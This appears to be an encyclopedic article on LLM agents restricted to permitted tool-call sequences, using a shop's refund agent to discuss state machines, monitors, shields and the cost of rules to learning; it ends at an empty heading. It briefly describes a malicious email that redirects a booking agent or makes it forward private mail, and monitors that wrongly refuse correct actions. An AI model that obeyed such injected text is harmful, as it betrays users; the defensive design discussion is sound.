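# Agents limited to permitted action sequences: design, performance and the cost to learning

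## What a constrained agent is and what it can still learn

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, and repeats this until it finishes its task or gives up. Some agents may take any action that the software around them makes possible. A constrained agent must follow rules, written beforehand by its designers, about which actions may follow which. It chooses among the permitted sequences using what it knows about the case at hand. Organisations have long governed their staff in the same way, through standard operating procedures for work such as classifying dangerous goods or sorting customer complaints.

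A permitted sequence is an order of actions that the rules allow. A choice point is a place in these sequences where the rules allow several next actions and the agent picks one based on context.

Much of the theory about such agents comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical score. Most agents now in commercial use are instead built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The model acts through tools, which are functions that do things such as search a database or send a payment. Each tool has a name and a description of the inputs it takes. When the model writes a request in the right form, known as a tool call, the software around it runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide for developers,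 describes typical agents as "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

### A refund agent with seven tools

Customer support is one of two uses that Anthropic picks out as particularly promising, and refunds are a natural place for rules because they move money. Suppose an online shop gives its agent seven tools: identify the customer, look up the order, check the refund rules, issue a refund, issue store credit, send a replacement, and escalate the case to a human colleague. The shop's rules allow five sequences:

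- identify, escalate
- identify, look up, escalate
- identify, look up, check, refund
- identify, look up, check, store credit
- identify, look up, check, escalate

With seven tools, there are 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 sequences of one to four calls, including those that repeat a tool. The rules permit five of these, and the agent has a choice at three points. After identifying the customer, it either looks up the order or escalates. After the look-up, it either checks the rules or escalates. After the check, it can issue a refund, give credit or escalate. No permitted sequence includes the seventh tool, which sends a replacement.

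*Beyond State Machines* (2026), a study of agents that carry out procedures on computer networks, represents a procedure as an ordered list of tool calls and compares it with the calls the agent made. Each request in that study has one correct list. For the refund agent, five lists can answer the same request, and the right one depends on what the look-up and the check return. The agent can therefore follow a permitted sequence and still make the wrong decision, for example by identifying, looking up, checking and then refunding even though the check showed that the customer had no claim.

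### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, the state s is everything about the agent's present situation that bears on its next decision. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes A(s) for the set of actions the agent can execute in state s. Rules restrict this set to the permitted actions, A_C(s). An action belongs to A_C(s) exactly when adding it to the calls made so far gives a permitted sequence or the beginning of one. For the refund agent, A(s) always contains all seven tools, while A_C(s) contains only "identify" at the start and only "check" and "escalate" after the look-up.

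After each action the agent receives a reward, r, a number that expresses how well things went. The shop might award ten points for a settled case and deduct fifty for money paid to the wrong person. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. What the policy should maximise is the return, which adds up the rewards and counts later ones for less:

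r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Its defining condition is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto stress that actions influence later states and, through them, later rewards. For example, the refund agent receives no reward for looking up an order, but the look-up helps it make a better decision two calls later.

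The Markov condition matters for rules about order. Whether the agent may issue a refund depends on the calls it has already made, so the state must include those calls, or at least the stage the procedure has reached. Language-model agents usually meet this requirement without extra work. Because they cannot see the full state of the world (whether the customer is lying, for instance), *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy over the full history of observations, actions and rewards. For the refund agent, that history is the transcript, which lists the calls.

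Many learners estimate Q from experience. The best-known method is Q-learning, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give as an update after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The new state is s′, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the agent values "check" at 5, receives no immediate reward for it, and reaches a state where it values the best next action at 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the estimate rises to 5 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 10 − 5) = 5.4. If the agent has to learn the best behaviour within its rules, the maximum is taken only over A_C(s′), because an action it is never allowed to take should not raise the value of the step before it.

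### From fixed scripts to agents that order their own steps

A fixed script permits one action in each state. If the shop always ran identify, look up, check and refund in that order, a language model might still write the messages to the customer, but it could not choose the next step. At the other extreme, an agent that chooses the order of its steps can use any of the seven tools at each turn, and the shop's procedure appears only as text in its instructions.

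In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four language models written business procedures that specified the required tool calls. The smallest model still produced an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per business domain, and 44 on a single procedure. Their alternative is step-by-step release, in which a server sends one instruction and waits for the agent to report it done before sending the next. The agent can still choose how to carry out the current step, but it can't look ahead or use the whole procedure to correct itself.

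The agent that chooses at choice points falls between these designs, and the usual terms do not quite cover it. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code directs the model and its tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Yet one of its workflows, routing, has a model sort incoming queries into general questions, refund requests and technical support before code takes over, which amounts to a single choice point. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, instead described constraints "ranging from no constraint all the way to a fully specified solution", and such a scale describes the refund agent better than two categories do.

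Designers can also constrain the order of an agent's stages without constraining its individual calls. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running long engineering simulations, moves its execution agent through a state machine, a finite set of stages with the allowed moves between them. The agent generates modelling operations, then verifies them. If a check fails, it moves to a refinement stage and then back to verification, and it can ask the engineer for help. Within each stage, it reasons and calls tools freely.

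The idea of writing down only part of an agent's behaviour is older than language models. Parr and Russell (1997) traced it to Hsu's partial programs, which worked with a logical planner, and brought it to reinforcement learning with their hierarchies of abstract machines. As Dietterich describes in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, programmers put a choice wherever they do not know which action is right. In the 2010s, researchers who prove properties of programs mathematically added the shield, a component that computes which actions are too risky in the current situation and blocks them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) fitted one to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Versions for language models followed from 2024, when Wu and colleagues published StateFlow, which treats solving a task as movement through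 a state machine, and Anthropic published its account of workflows. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that existing designs of this kind fix the stages before a run begins, so the agent cannot add a stage in response to what it discovers during the run.

### Three kinds of learning

An agent limited to permitted action sequences can still improve. Training changes the numbers inside it, either a language model's weights or a simpler learner's Q values. After many cases, the refund agent might learn to offer store credit more often to customers who order every month. Training can use stored runs or fresh interaction, and when the rules are enforced, both contain only permitted sequences.

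Keeping notes changes what the agent reads but leaves the model's weights unchanged. If one courier habitually marks parcels as delivered a day early, the agent can record this in a file and consult it in later cases. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, count this as a change of policy because they define a policy to include the prompt and the memory as well as the model. They call an agent self-evolving only if such changes come from its own experience and have a lasting effect on its policy, and if it has some means of exploring or starting to learn on its own initiative. Notes can also be false. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes a medical agent that has to remember how it handled a type of tumour without storing spurious associations, although the outcomes that would show which associations are real arrive weeks later. A shop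 has the same problem with disputed card payments.

The third kind of learning changes the procedure. The shop, or the agent itself if it has the authority, could add "identify, look up, check, replacement" as a sixth sequence. Only this kind of learning alters A_C(s). Training and notes can change the agent's choices at the three choice points, but they can never produce a replacement.

Surveys of self-improving agents divide the field differently. Gao and colleagues name four parts that can change: the model, its context, its tools and the architecture that controls the workflow. A new tool or a new workflow alters which action sequences are possible, so both count as part of the procedure here. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* describes a slow loop that updates the model and a fast, reversible loop that updates everything around it, including the prompt, memory and control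 logic. That grouping is useful for judging how easily a change can be undone, but it is too coarse for a constrained agent because it puts notes together with edits to the control logic, and only the edits can authorise a tool call.

A procedure can also be written as a declarative template or as an executable graph. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) groups declarative workflow templates with prompts and memory, and treats executable workflow graphs as part of the system's architecture. This distinction is useful because a model may not follow instructions in a prompt, but it can't use a tool that code withholds. According to Gao and colleagues, systems that revise themselves with no human involvement are still an aspiration, so for now a person is usually involved in changing the procedure.

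### What the rules save and what they cost

The most obvious benefit is fewer harmful errors. In every permitted sequence, the agent must identify the customer, find the order and check the rules before it pays anyone. If the software enforces this, a fraudster cannot get the agent to skip these steps by sending a persuasive message. The protection covers only the sequence of calls, so the agent can still enter the wrong amount or ignore the result of the check.

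Rules also shrink the search. If the record of calls is the whole state, an agent free to make any call can face 400 different records of zero to three calls. With seven actions to evaluate at each, it has 2,800 values to learn. The permitted sequences leave four records and eight values, and one of the eight (identify, at the start) involves no decision. In a simulated maze, Parr and Russell's constrained learner needed 270,000 steps to reach a level that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. They rightly add that the speed-up reflects the knowledge their program supplied, since whoever wrote it had already done part of the searching.

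The two gains can reinforce each other. In one of the grid worlds in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent must keep away from an adversary. A shield computes beforehand which moves would let the adversary catch the agent, so the agent can use its training for the task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

The rules also exclude some good behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot doesn't have to learn the motor control, but the skill fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. In the shop, suppose one customer in ten has received a broken kettle and wants a working one. In those cases a replacement would be worth 10 points and a refund 6. If the rules lose nothing in the other cases, the ban on replacements loses 4 points in one case out of ten, or 0.4 per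 case on average. The loss from a constraint is the value of the best behaviour available without the rules minus the value of the best behaviour within them.

The performance lost to the rules can never be negative, because an agent without rules could always choose to act as if it had them. But removing the rules might not improve the shop's actual agent, because this loss is defined by comparing the best possible performance with and without them. A real learner with limited experience may come close to the best of five sequences and stay far from the best of 2,800. Klissarov and colleagues see the same trade-off across their field, where agents with built-in structure typically give up some final performance to learn from less data. They also warn that poorly fitting structure can slow learning, in addition to the loss in final performance.

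The remaining drawback, which is harder to notice, is that an agent never sees the result of an action it never takes. Statisticians can estimate from old records how a different policy would have done. The standard method weights each recorded reward by one over the probability with which the old policy chose that action, so the result of an action chosen with probability one in ten counts tenfold. An action with probability zero has no recorded rewards to weight. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims show in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) that existing learning methods can fail badly on records with such gaps. One remedy they examine is to consider only actions that the old policy sometimes took. With the refund agent's records, that would help to choose between refund, credit and escalation, but the value of a replacement would remain unknown.

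Because the agent never sends replacements, the shop cannot work out from its records how much the ban on them loses, however many cases pile up. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) offers a partial solution for rules that switch from one action to another, using similar cases in which the old policy chose differently. If the shop allowed refunds up to 50 euros and only credit above that, it could fairly compare orders of 49 and 51 euros. A ban that applies to every order allows no such comparison. The human colleagues who take over escalated cases may send replacements, and their records would give some evidence of the results, though mostly for the kind of customer whose case the agent hands on.

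## Deciding what to fix and what to leave to the agent

The shop can't learn from its records what it loses by banning replacements, yet it has to set its rules before the agent handles its first case. So far those rules fix only the order of the calls. A designer can also fix which tools the agent has, what goes into each call, when the agent stops and when it asks a person. The designer can choose how strict to be about each of these separately.

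### What a designer can fix

Withholding a tool is the bluntest measure and the easiest to enforce. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a company whose agent can read live systems and write bug reports for engineers but can't change anything. Designers can also merge tools. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a retail case in which composite tools replaced chains of small calls, and the number of calls fell from 11 to 2. A merged tool fixes the order of the steps inside it, so if the shop built the check into the refund tool, it would no longer need a rule that the check comes first.

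Whether to fix the inputs to a call, known as its arguments, is a separate decision. To prevent refunds of the wrong amount, the shop could let the agent choose "refund" but have code copy the order number and the sum from the look-up.

A step limit or a check can end an agent's run. One of Qiu and colleagues' systems sorts crash reports from a phone app. When it can't match a crash to a line in the company's code, it hands the case to a person, because a model left to continue would guess which team was responsible.

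*READY or Not* (2026) treats the decision to involve a person as a separate setting. It runs the agent on a company's workflow, searches for the cheapest arrangement of human involvement within set limits on reliability and risk, then freezes that arrangement and tests it on new cases. More evidence about the agent can allow less human review, even if the agent stays the same. In a case study on financial questions, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports that the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as experts graded more answers beforehand. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

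### Who picks the next step

Designs for fixing the order of steps differ mainly in who picks the next one.

| Design | Who picks the next step | The refund agent after the look-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Code | Code runs the check and picks refund, credit or escalation from the result; the model only reads the customer's message and writes the reply |
| Step-by-step release | A server that sends one instruction at a time | The agent receives "check the refund rules", does so, reports back and waits |
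| State machine with choice points | The agent, from a short list | The agent either checks the rules or escalates |
| Free planning under a monitor | The agent, from all seven tools | The agent may attempt any call; the monitor refuses a refund without an earlier check |

Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba built a fixed program of this kind. An expert writes the procedure as ordinary source code, called a blueprint, and an engine runs it. The code always determines the path, and at marked points it calls a language model for a bounded job such as interpreting an error log.

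They tested the design on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips of several days. A plan must meet the traveller's explicit requirements, such as a budget, and commonsense ones, such as never visiting the same restaurant twice. The blueprint keeps a list of restaurants already used and removes them from the options before the model chooses. Its plans met every requirement in 35.56% of cases, compared with 18% for ATLAS, a system of cooperating agents from Google, using the same model, and 10.4% for ReAct, a plain loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. The gain came from the commonsense requirements. ATLAS did slightly better on the explicit ones, meeting all of them in 42% of its plans, compared with 38.89% for the blueprint.

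To test whether the blueprint's advantage came from knowledge the other systems lacked, Qiu and colleagues wrote the same requirements into those systems' prompts and ran 100 tasks. The blueprint scored 37.2 and the best competitor 24.5, a gap they attribute to enforcement itself.

The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports 11 commonsense violations in 1,000 plans, but by its own pass rates nearly half of the blueprint's plans broke at least one commonsense requirement. The blueprint's pass rate of 35.56% equals 64 out of 180, the size of the benchmark's smaller validation set. No whole number of successes in three runs of 1,000 tasks gives that figure, so the systems may have faced different tasks. The 100-task comparison reports a score of 37.2, defined as the average of two rates, but the main results put those rates at 92.71% and 49.76%,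 which average about 71. A check in code plausibly prevents errors that an instruction does not, but these results don't establish that it doubles success.

The same paper also describes a working deployment, and this evidence is easier to interpret. A blueprint diagnoses servers that run out of memory. Taking a memory snapshot briefly freezes the server, so the engine blocks snapshots while the server is still handling customers. Before the company added this guard, about six snapshots per quarter froze a server in use, and afterwards none did. The figures are the company's own and there was no control group, but the mechanism is simple enough to make them credible.

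Step-by-step release suits a company that already has its procedures written in prose and doesn't want to program them. Schabert and Peters tested it on procedures from 13 business domains. The server tracks progress through the agent's own reports, so it can release the next step after one is wrongly reported as done, unless something else checks the work.

A state machine with choice points, the design behind StateFlow, lets the agent use what it has just learned, within limits. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of deciding after each result by comparing two extremes. In one, a model wrote a complete workflow in advance, including branches and loops, and software ran it unchanged on every case. In the other, the model saw the case and chose one call at a time, reading each result before choosing the next. The benchmark contains 650 company procedures, 3,220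 cases and 64 tools. Its accuracy score combines agreement with a reference run and correct effects on the simulated systems.

Every model was more accurate when it chose one call at a time. The advantage was 40.67 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and, with extended reasoning, 15.12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.53 for Claude Opus 5. Choosing one call at a time also took 23.2 times as many model calls, averaged over three models.

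The arguments passed to each call seem to cause most of the difficulty. Liu and colleagues let models revise their workflows after seeing them run. In the three models they examined closely, 92.6% of the improvement came from repairing workflows that were initially invalid, usually because a step had the wrong type of input or referred wrongly to an earlier result. This suggests that the order of calls is easier to set in advance than the flow of data between them. A human expert with time to test might avoid many of these errors, so the result applies most directly to workflows that models write. Several of the team work at Workato, a workflow-automation company.

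An agent has the most freedom when it plans for itself under a monitor. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents projects whose steps depended on one another. Over 44 turns, a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each step exactly once, when the user asked for it and its prerequisites were complete, unless the user explicitly ordered a repeat. Qwen3-235B, an open model, got 38% of ten-step projects entirely right when it had only the conversation to go by. It got 55% right with an accurate checklist and 84% with a direct instruction at each turn. When a monitor also refused steps that were finished, cancelled or still blocked, it got 98% right.

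The last figure is weak evidence about the agent's judgement, because a program with no memory that attempted everything the user requested would have scored 99% behind the same monitor. A monitor also can't make an agent act. Most of the remaining failures were steps that never happened, and in about half of those the monitor had wrongly classed an available step as blocked.

### Matching the design to the work

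A fixed program is easiest to justify when the task already has a known structure. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) assign customs codes to products in six fixed stages that follow the tariff's own hierarchy of chapters, headings and subheadings. The model can reconsider a candidate within a stage but can't rearrange the stages. With the best model they used, the system found the right six-digit code for 64.2% of products on a public benchmark. They argue that the tariff already sets the order of the stages, so the model doesn't need to work it out, though they don't object in general to agents that plan for themselves.

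For audits, each stage of their system also leaves a structured record that cites the tariff notes behind its decision, so a customs officer can dispute one step without repeating the rest. A free agent's transcript also records every call, but the agent may make different sequences of calls for two similar products, which makes its decisions harder to compare.

The argument for a fixed program weakens as the cases become more varied. Qiu and colleagues' program solved 97% of tasks in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks that follow a few templates, while the free loop solved 91%. On ScienceWorld, which simulates school experiments, the program solved 17 of 30 tasks and the free loop solved 13. Both approaches failed on experiments in plant growth and genetics, where the agent has to discover things that no one can write into a procedure beforehand.

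A company can look for such variety in its own records before it builds anything. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) proposes using the event log of an existing process to decide which parts could support an autonomous agent, based on how much recorded experience there is of each part, how unpredictable it is and how risky it is. The shop might find thousands of similar late-delivery cases in its log and only a handful of disputes over custom orders. The agent could handle late deliveries with a fixed sequence, while the disputes might need a choice point or a person.

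Individual calls differ in how easily they can be undone. The shop can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, but it usually can't recover money refunded to a fraudster. It therefore makes sense to fix the steps that must come before a refund and to leave the agent more freedom over credit. Qiu and colleagues go further in their deployed systems, where the model only makes suggestions and a person reviews every draft report before anyone acts on it.

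### When the rules pay for themselves

The shop can put rough numbers on the choice. Suppose it refines its estimate for damaged goods, which make up 10% of cases. Postage lowers the value of a replacement from 10 points to 9. Some customers who wanted a working kettle and got their money back shop elsewhere afterwards, which lowers the value of the best permitted action from 6 to 4. The loss caused by the rules, or the price of the constraint, is then

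0.1 × (9 − 4) = 0.5 points per case.

Let p be the probability that a free agent makes a harmful call in a given case, and suppose each such call loses 50 points. Rules that stop every harmful call save an average of 50p points per case. They are worthwhile when 50p is greater than 0.5, or when p exceeds 1%. If they stop only 80% of harmful calls, they save 40p, and the threshold rises to 1.25%.

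This calculation assumes that the free agent would use its freedom well. If it recognised only half of the damaged-goods cases and otherwise chose as the rules require, freedom would gain 0.25 points per case, and fully effective rules would be worthwhile from p = 0.5%. Mistaken refusals raise the threshold. If the rules stop 80% of harmful calls but also block a correct action worth 10 points in one case out of a hundred, the loss from the rules rises by 0.1 to 0.6 points per case, and the threshold becomes 0.6 ÷ 40 = 1.5%.

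When a rule depends on interpreting free text, the harm from mistaken refusals can outweigh the rule's benefits. Zhang, Kweon and Han tested this on PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise when to take a planned action. A monitor that enforced a model's judgement of the timing refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which the agent was right to take. The smaller agent, Qwen3.6-35B, scored 0.63 without the monitor and 0.55 with it.

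It is also hard to establish that p is below 1%. An agent with p at 1% would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent trial cases without a harmful call. The shop would need about 300 cases without one to bring that chance below 5%, and the trial would have to include the kind of fraudster the shop sees in practice.

### What a better model changes

Rules that are worthwhile for today's agent can stop being worthwhile when the model improves. If today's agent makes a harmful call in 2% of cases, fully effective rules save 1 point per case and lose 0.5. If its successor makes one in 0.5% of cases, the same rules save only 0.25 points and still lose 0.5, so the shop would do better without them. The successor may also be better at spotting broken kettles, in which case the ban on replacements would lose more points.

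The project experiments show the first effect. Working from the conversation alone, agents correctly completed 32% of the larger projects with Qwen3.6-35B, 50% with Qwen3-235B, and 63% when Qwen3-235B reasoned before each turn. With the monitor, they completed 97%, 98% and 93%. The monitor's advantage fell from 65 points to 30, mainly because the agents did better without it.

Yet capability alone doesn't determine p. Zhang, Kweon and Han also compiled the rules of a simulated airline's customer service into a monitor. The monitor raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% and cut the share of its conversations with wrongful changes to the airline's records from 54% to 35%. It changed nothing for the smaller, weaker Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted such changes and had only 3.5% of conversations containing anything the monitor could catch.

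Instructions matter too, because a capable agent can misread a request and competently do the wrong thing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the project experiments, completed 16 of 32 projects correctly without a sentence in the instructions telling it to do each step only once, and all 32 with it.

The cost of a harmful call can also change. A shop that trusts a better model may raise its refund limit from 50 euros to 500. If p halves while the average loss grows tenfold, the rules save five times as much as before.

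### Reusable workflows and the branches nobody listed

The calculation so far leaves out the effort of writing and testing the procedure. Qiu and colleagues' blueprints are short, with 87 lines of code for handling leave requests and 332 for the memory diagnosis. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with a model's help, more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the others stalled because the business rules were contradictory. Passing a basic test doesn't show that a workflow can withstand attack, though, and thorough testing takes much more effort.

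In *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026) propose to spread the effort of building a workflow over many users. They argue that an agent that improvises a plan in seconds skips the design, testing and gradual release that made ordinary software dependable. In their store, a team of engineering agents would build and test a workflow when a new kind of request arrives. Personal agents would then look up that workflow for similar requests.

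Their example is a request to book the accommodation that a friend recommended by email. An improvising agent searches the inbox, where a malicious message could redirect the agent to a different property or make it forward private mail. In the engineered version, a model only recognises recommendations and extracts the details. Code checks that the link leads to a trusted booking site, and a booking button appears beside the message. If an attacker fools the model, the user sees a button in the wrong place, but no booking happens unless they click it.

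Geambasu and colleagues state but do not test the two assumptions their proposal depends on: that automated engineering can produce workflows this robust, and that enough requests are alike for reuse to cover the expense. They also note that a workflow general enough for many users is harder to secure, and that a chain of individually tested workflows has not been tested as a whole. If the agent improvises while it waits for a new workflow, that first request gets no extra protection.

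Li (2026), in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, doubts that designers can write down enough of an agent's steps in advance. One person can choose the transistor sizes for a small circuit in a day, but larger designs involve many more decisions, trade-offs and exchanges between specialists. Li considers fixed flow graphs "only suitable for standardized tasks with fully enumerable execution paths". Li also notes, when discussing training data for chip-design software, that failures often come from a rare combination of ordinary conditions. Branches drawn by hand would have trouble covering such combinations, since ten conditions with four possible values each give more than a million. Li works for a chip-design company and, like Geambasu and colleagues, offers no experiment.

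Much of the disagreement depends on how often a new request resembles an old one. Hotel bookings probably repeat far more than chip designs do, but neither paper measures this. Li's objection is also stronger against procedures that list what an agent may do than against rules that list what it may not. The shop can require a check before any payment without foreseeing the broken kettle. Geambasu and colleagues count such ordering rules among the possible forms of a workflow, so the two positions are compatible to that extent. But an agent limited only by prohibitions may still do anything harmful that nobody thought to forbid.

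### How companies build their agents

Most teams that have described their working agents fix the order of the main steps. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, and 16 of them used predefined workflows. One agent, which prepares insurance approvals for doctors, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but it chooses how to complete each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

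In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The teams said they limited steps to keep control and allow expert review, and because planning was unpredictable and responses were slow. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as fixed industry rates. They also studied systems that had reached at least a pilot, so the results can't show how many constrained or unconstrained agents failed earlier. The leading models in the interviews were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, all older than the strongest models in AgentOrch.

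A later study, *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), found similar caution among twelve companies asked about their most advanced production use. Seven had assistants for work such as writing and explaining code, four gave agents bounded tasks such as code review, and one ran several agents together in a service for clients. In the companies with bounded tasks, people, tests or other safeguards checked the output before it went further.

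Publicly shared designs look different. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect applications by drawing a graph. The model's main task was planning or acting as an agent in 16.64% of them. Far more used a model to write text or extract information within a larger automated process. Human approval steps and fallback paths for when the model's output fails were relatively uncommon, though a company may add safeguards to a template before using it. Drawing the graph fixes at least part of the order of steps, but someone has to add human approval separately.

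## Writing the permitted sequences with choice points

A company usually starts from a page of prose, whether it then draws its procedure as a graph or writes it as code. The shop's page might set out the steps from identifying the customer to settling the claim, and add that staff should pass a case to a colleague if they get stuck. A person can follow that instruction, but software needs an exact definition of "stuck" and a list of what the agent may do then.

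### From prose to a state machine

The shop first names each stage after what the agent has established so far, such as "order found", because the name of the last call wouldn't show whether the call had worked. For each stage, the shop lists the permitted calls and the stage that follows each one, and marks the choice points. It then adds exits for failures, because the five permitted sequences cover only cases where every call succeeds, but customers mistype their details and payment services time out.

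| Stage | Permitted calls and the stage that follows | Stage after a failed call |
|---|---|---|
| Start | identify → Identified | Identification failed |
| Identified | look up → Order found; escalate → Closed | Look-up failed |
| Order found | check → Checked; escalate → Closed | Check failed |
| Checked | refund, store credit or escalate → Closed | Needs a person |
| Identification failed | identify → Identified; escalate → Closed | Needs a person |
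| Look-up failed | look up → Order found; escalate → Closed | Needs a person |
| Check failed | check → Checked; escalate → Closed | Needs a person |
| Needs a person | escalate → Closed | (see below) |
| Closed | none | none |

The agent may retry once if an identification, look-up or check fails. A failed payment goes straight to a person, because the money may have left the account before the connection dropped, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. If an escalation fails at any stage, code ends the run and alerts a member of staff.

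Four of the nine stages exist only to handle failures. They raise the number of permitted sequences from 5 to 46, of which 39 contain a repeated call. Few people would want to write or check that list by hand, which is the main practical reason to write a machine instead. Software can also build such a machine from recorded runs, but here the shop's staff write it.

The Checked stage is the same whether or not the customer has a valid claim, so the agent can still refund the wrong person. The shop could split the stage into "claim valid" and "claim invalid" and allow no refund from "claim invalid". Each split moves a decision from the agent to the designers, who then have another stage to write and test. Splitting works only where the tool returns an answer that code can read, and the shop may prefer to leave borderline claims to the agent.

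This machine also doesn't let the agent return to an earlier state. If the agent learns from the check that it found the wrong order, it can only escalate. The shop could permit another look-up from Checked, but would then need to limit how many times the agent can repeat the loop.

### Hierarchies of abstract machines

A state machine with choice points becomes a learning problem once the agent has a score to maximise. Parr and Russell worked out how to solve that problem for machines made of four kinds of state:

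- An action state carries out an action in the environment.
- A call state starts another machine, in the way a program calls a subroutine.
- A choice state offers several next machine states and leaves the pick to the learner.
- A stop state ends the current machine and returns control to its caller.

After an action or a call, the next machine state depends on the current one and on features of the environment, possibly with some randomness.

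For the refund agent, the shop could write a small machine called Verify, which looks up the order, checks the rules and stops. The main machine identifies the customer and reaches a choice state, where the agent either calls Verify or escalates. When Verify stops, the agent reaches a second choice state and chooses a refund, credit or escalation. This version excludes one permitted sequence (identify, look up, escalate) because the agent can't make a choice inside Verify.

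In Parr and Russell's example, a simulated robot moves through a maze of hallways with obstacles. The top machine chooses one of four directions and gets control back at each intersection or corner. Below it, four machines, one per direction, move the robot along a hallway. When they meet an obstacle, they choose among four methods, two that back away and two that follow the wall. Following the wall is quick but fails at obstacles that are hollow on the near side, while backing away always works in this maze but can waste time. Programmers can know this in advance without knowing which method suits which hallway, so they leave that choice open.

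To find the best choices, Parr and Russell combine the machine with the environment. Each state of the combined process pairs a situation in the environment with a position in the machine. In one such state, the order is a kettle bought in May and Verify is about to run the check. At an action state, the environment changes as it normally would and the machine moves on. At a choice state, only the machine's position changes, and there is no reward. The combined process is also a Markov decision process, and its best policy is the best policy for the original environment among those that follow the machine.

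Pairing every machine state with every situation could make the problem much larger, but many pairs can never occur, and in most of the others the machine permits only one action. Parr and Russell remove those pairs, leaving a smaller problem whose only states are the choice points. If the record of calls is the whole state and there are no failures, the refund agent's problem shrinks to two choice points and five values, compared with 2,800 values for an agent free to make any call.

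The time between choice points varies, since choosing Verify leads to two calls and choosing to escalate leads to one. This variation makes the process a semi-Markov decision process. The only change to the value calculation is that it discounts later rewards more when more steps have passed.

The learner doesn't have to build this smaller problem explicitly. It keeps a running total, R, of the discounted rewards since the last choice point, and the accumulated discount, D, which is γ multiplied by itself once for each step taken. When it reaches a new choice point, it updates the value of its last choice:

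Q([s, m], a) ← Q([s, m], a) + α [R + D · V([s′, m′]) − Q([s, m], a)]

Here s and m are the states of the environment and the machine at the previous choice point, a is the choice the agent made there, and V([s′, m′]) is the value of the best choice at the new choice point.

Suppose every call loses the shop 1 point because the customer has to wait, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The agent has identified a customer, values Verify at 5 and chooses it. The look-up brings −1 and the check brings −1 × 0.9, so R = −1.9. Two calls have passed, so D = 0.9² = 0.81. At the new choice point, the best choice is a refund, which the agent values at 10. The estimate for Verify rises to

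5 + 0.1 × (−1.9 + 0.81 × 10 − 5) = 5.12.

Ordinary Q-learning would first adjust its value for the check, and its value for the look-up only in a later case. Here, one update carries the result from the end of Verify back to its beginning.

Parr and Russell prove that this method finds the best choice at every choice point with probability 1, in any environment with finitely many states. This holds as long as the learner keeps trying the alternatives and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The method needs no model of the environment.

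Their maze has about 3,600 states. Each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise takes the robot sideways. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 5, and γ is 0.999. They first gave a planning algorithm the full model of the maze. It took 4,544 seconds to find the best policy without the machine. With the machine, it took 1,051 seconds, of which 866 went to building the smaller problem and 185 to solving it. The two times are not strictly comparable, because the shorter run finds only the best policy that the machine allows.

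In the learning experiment, the constrained learner needed only about a thirtieth of the steps, and ordinary Q-learning, averaged over ten runs, had still not matched its final performance after 20,000,000 steps. In theory, Q-learning must at least match it eventually, since it can do everything the machine allows. The experiment therefore shows how long an agent can go without benefiting from its extra freedom. However, it covers only one maze and one well-made machine, which used simulated sonar signals to discard pointless choices such as heading into a wall.

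### Options

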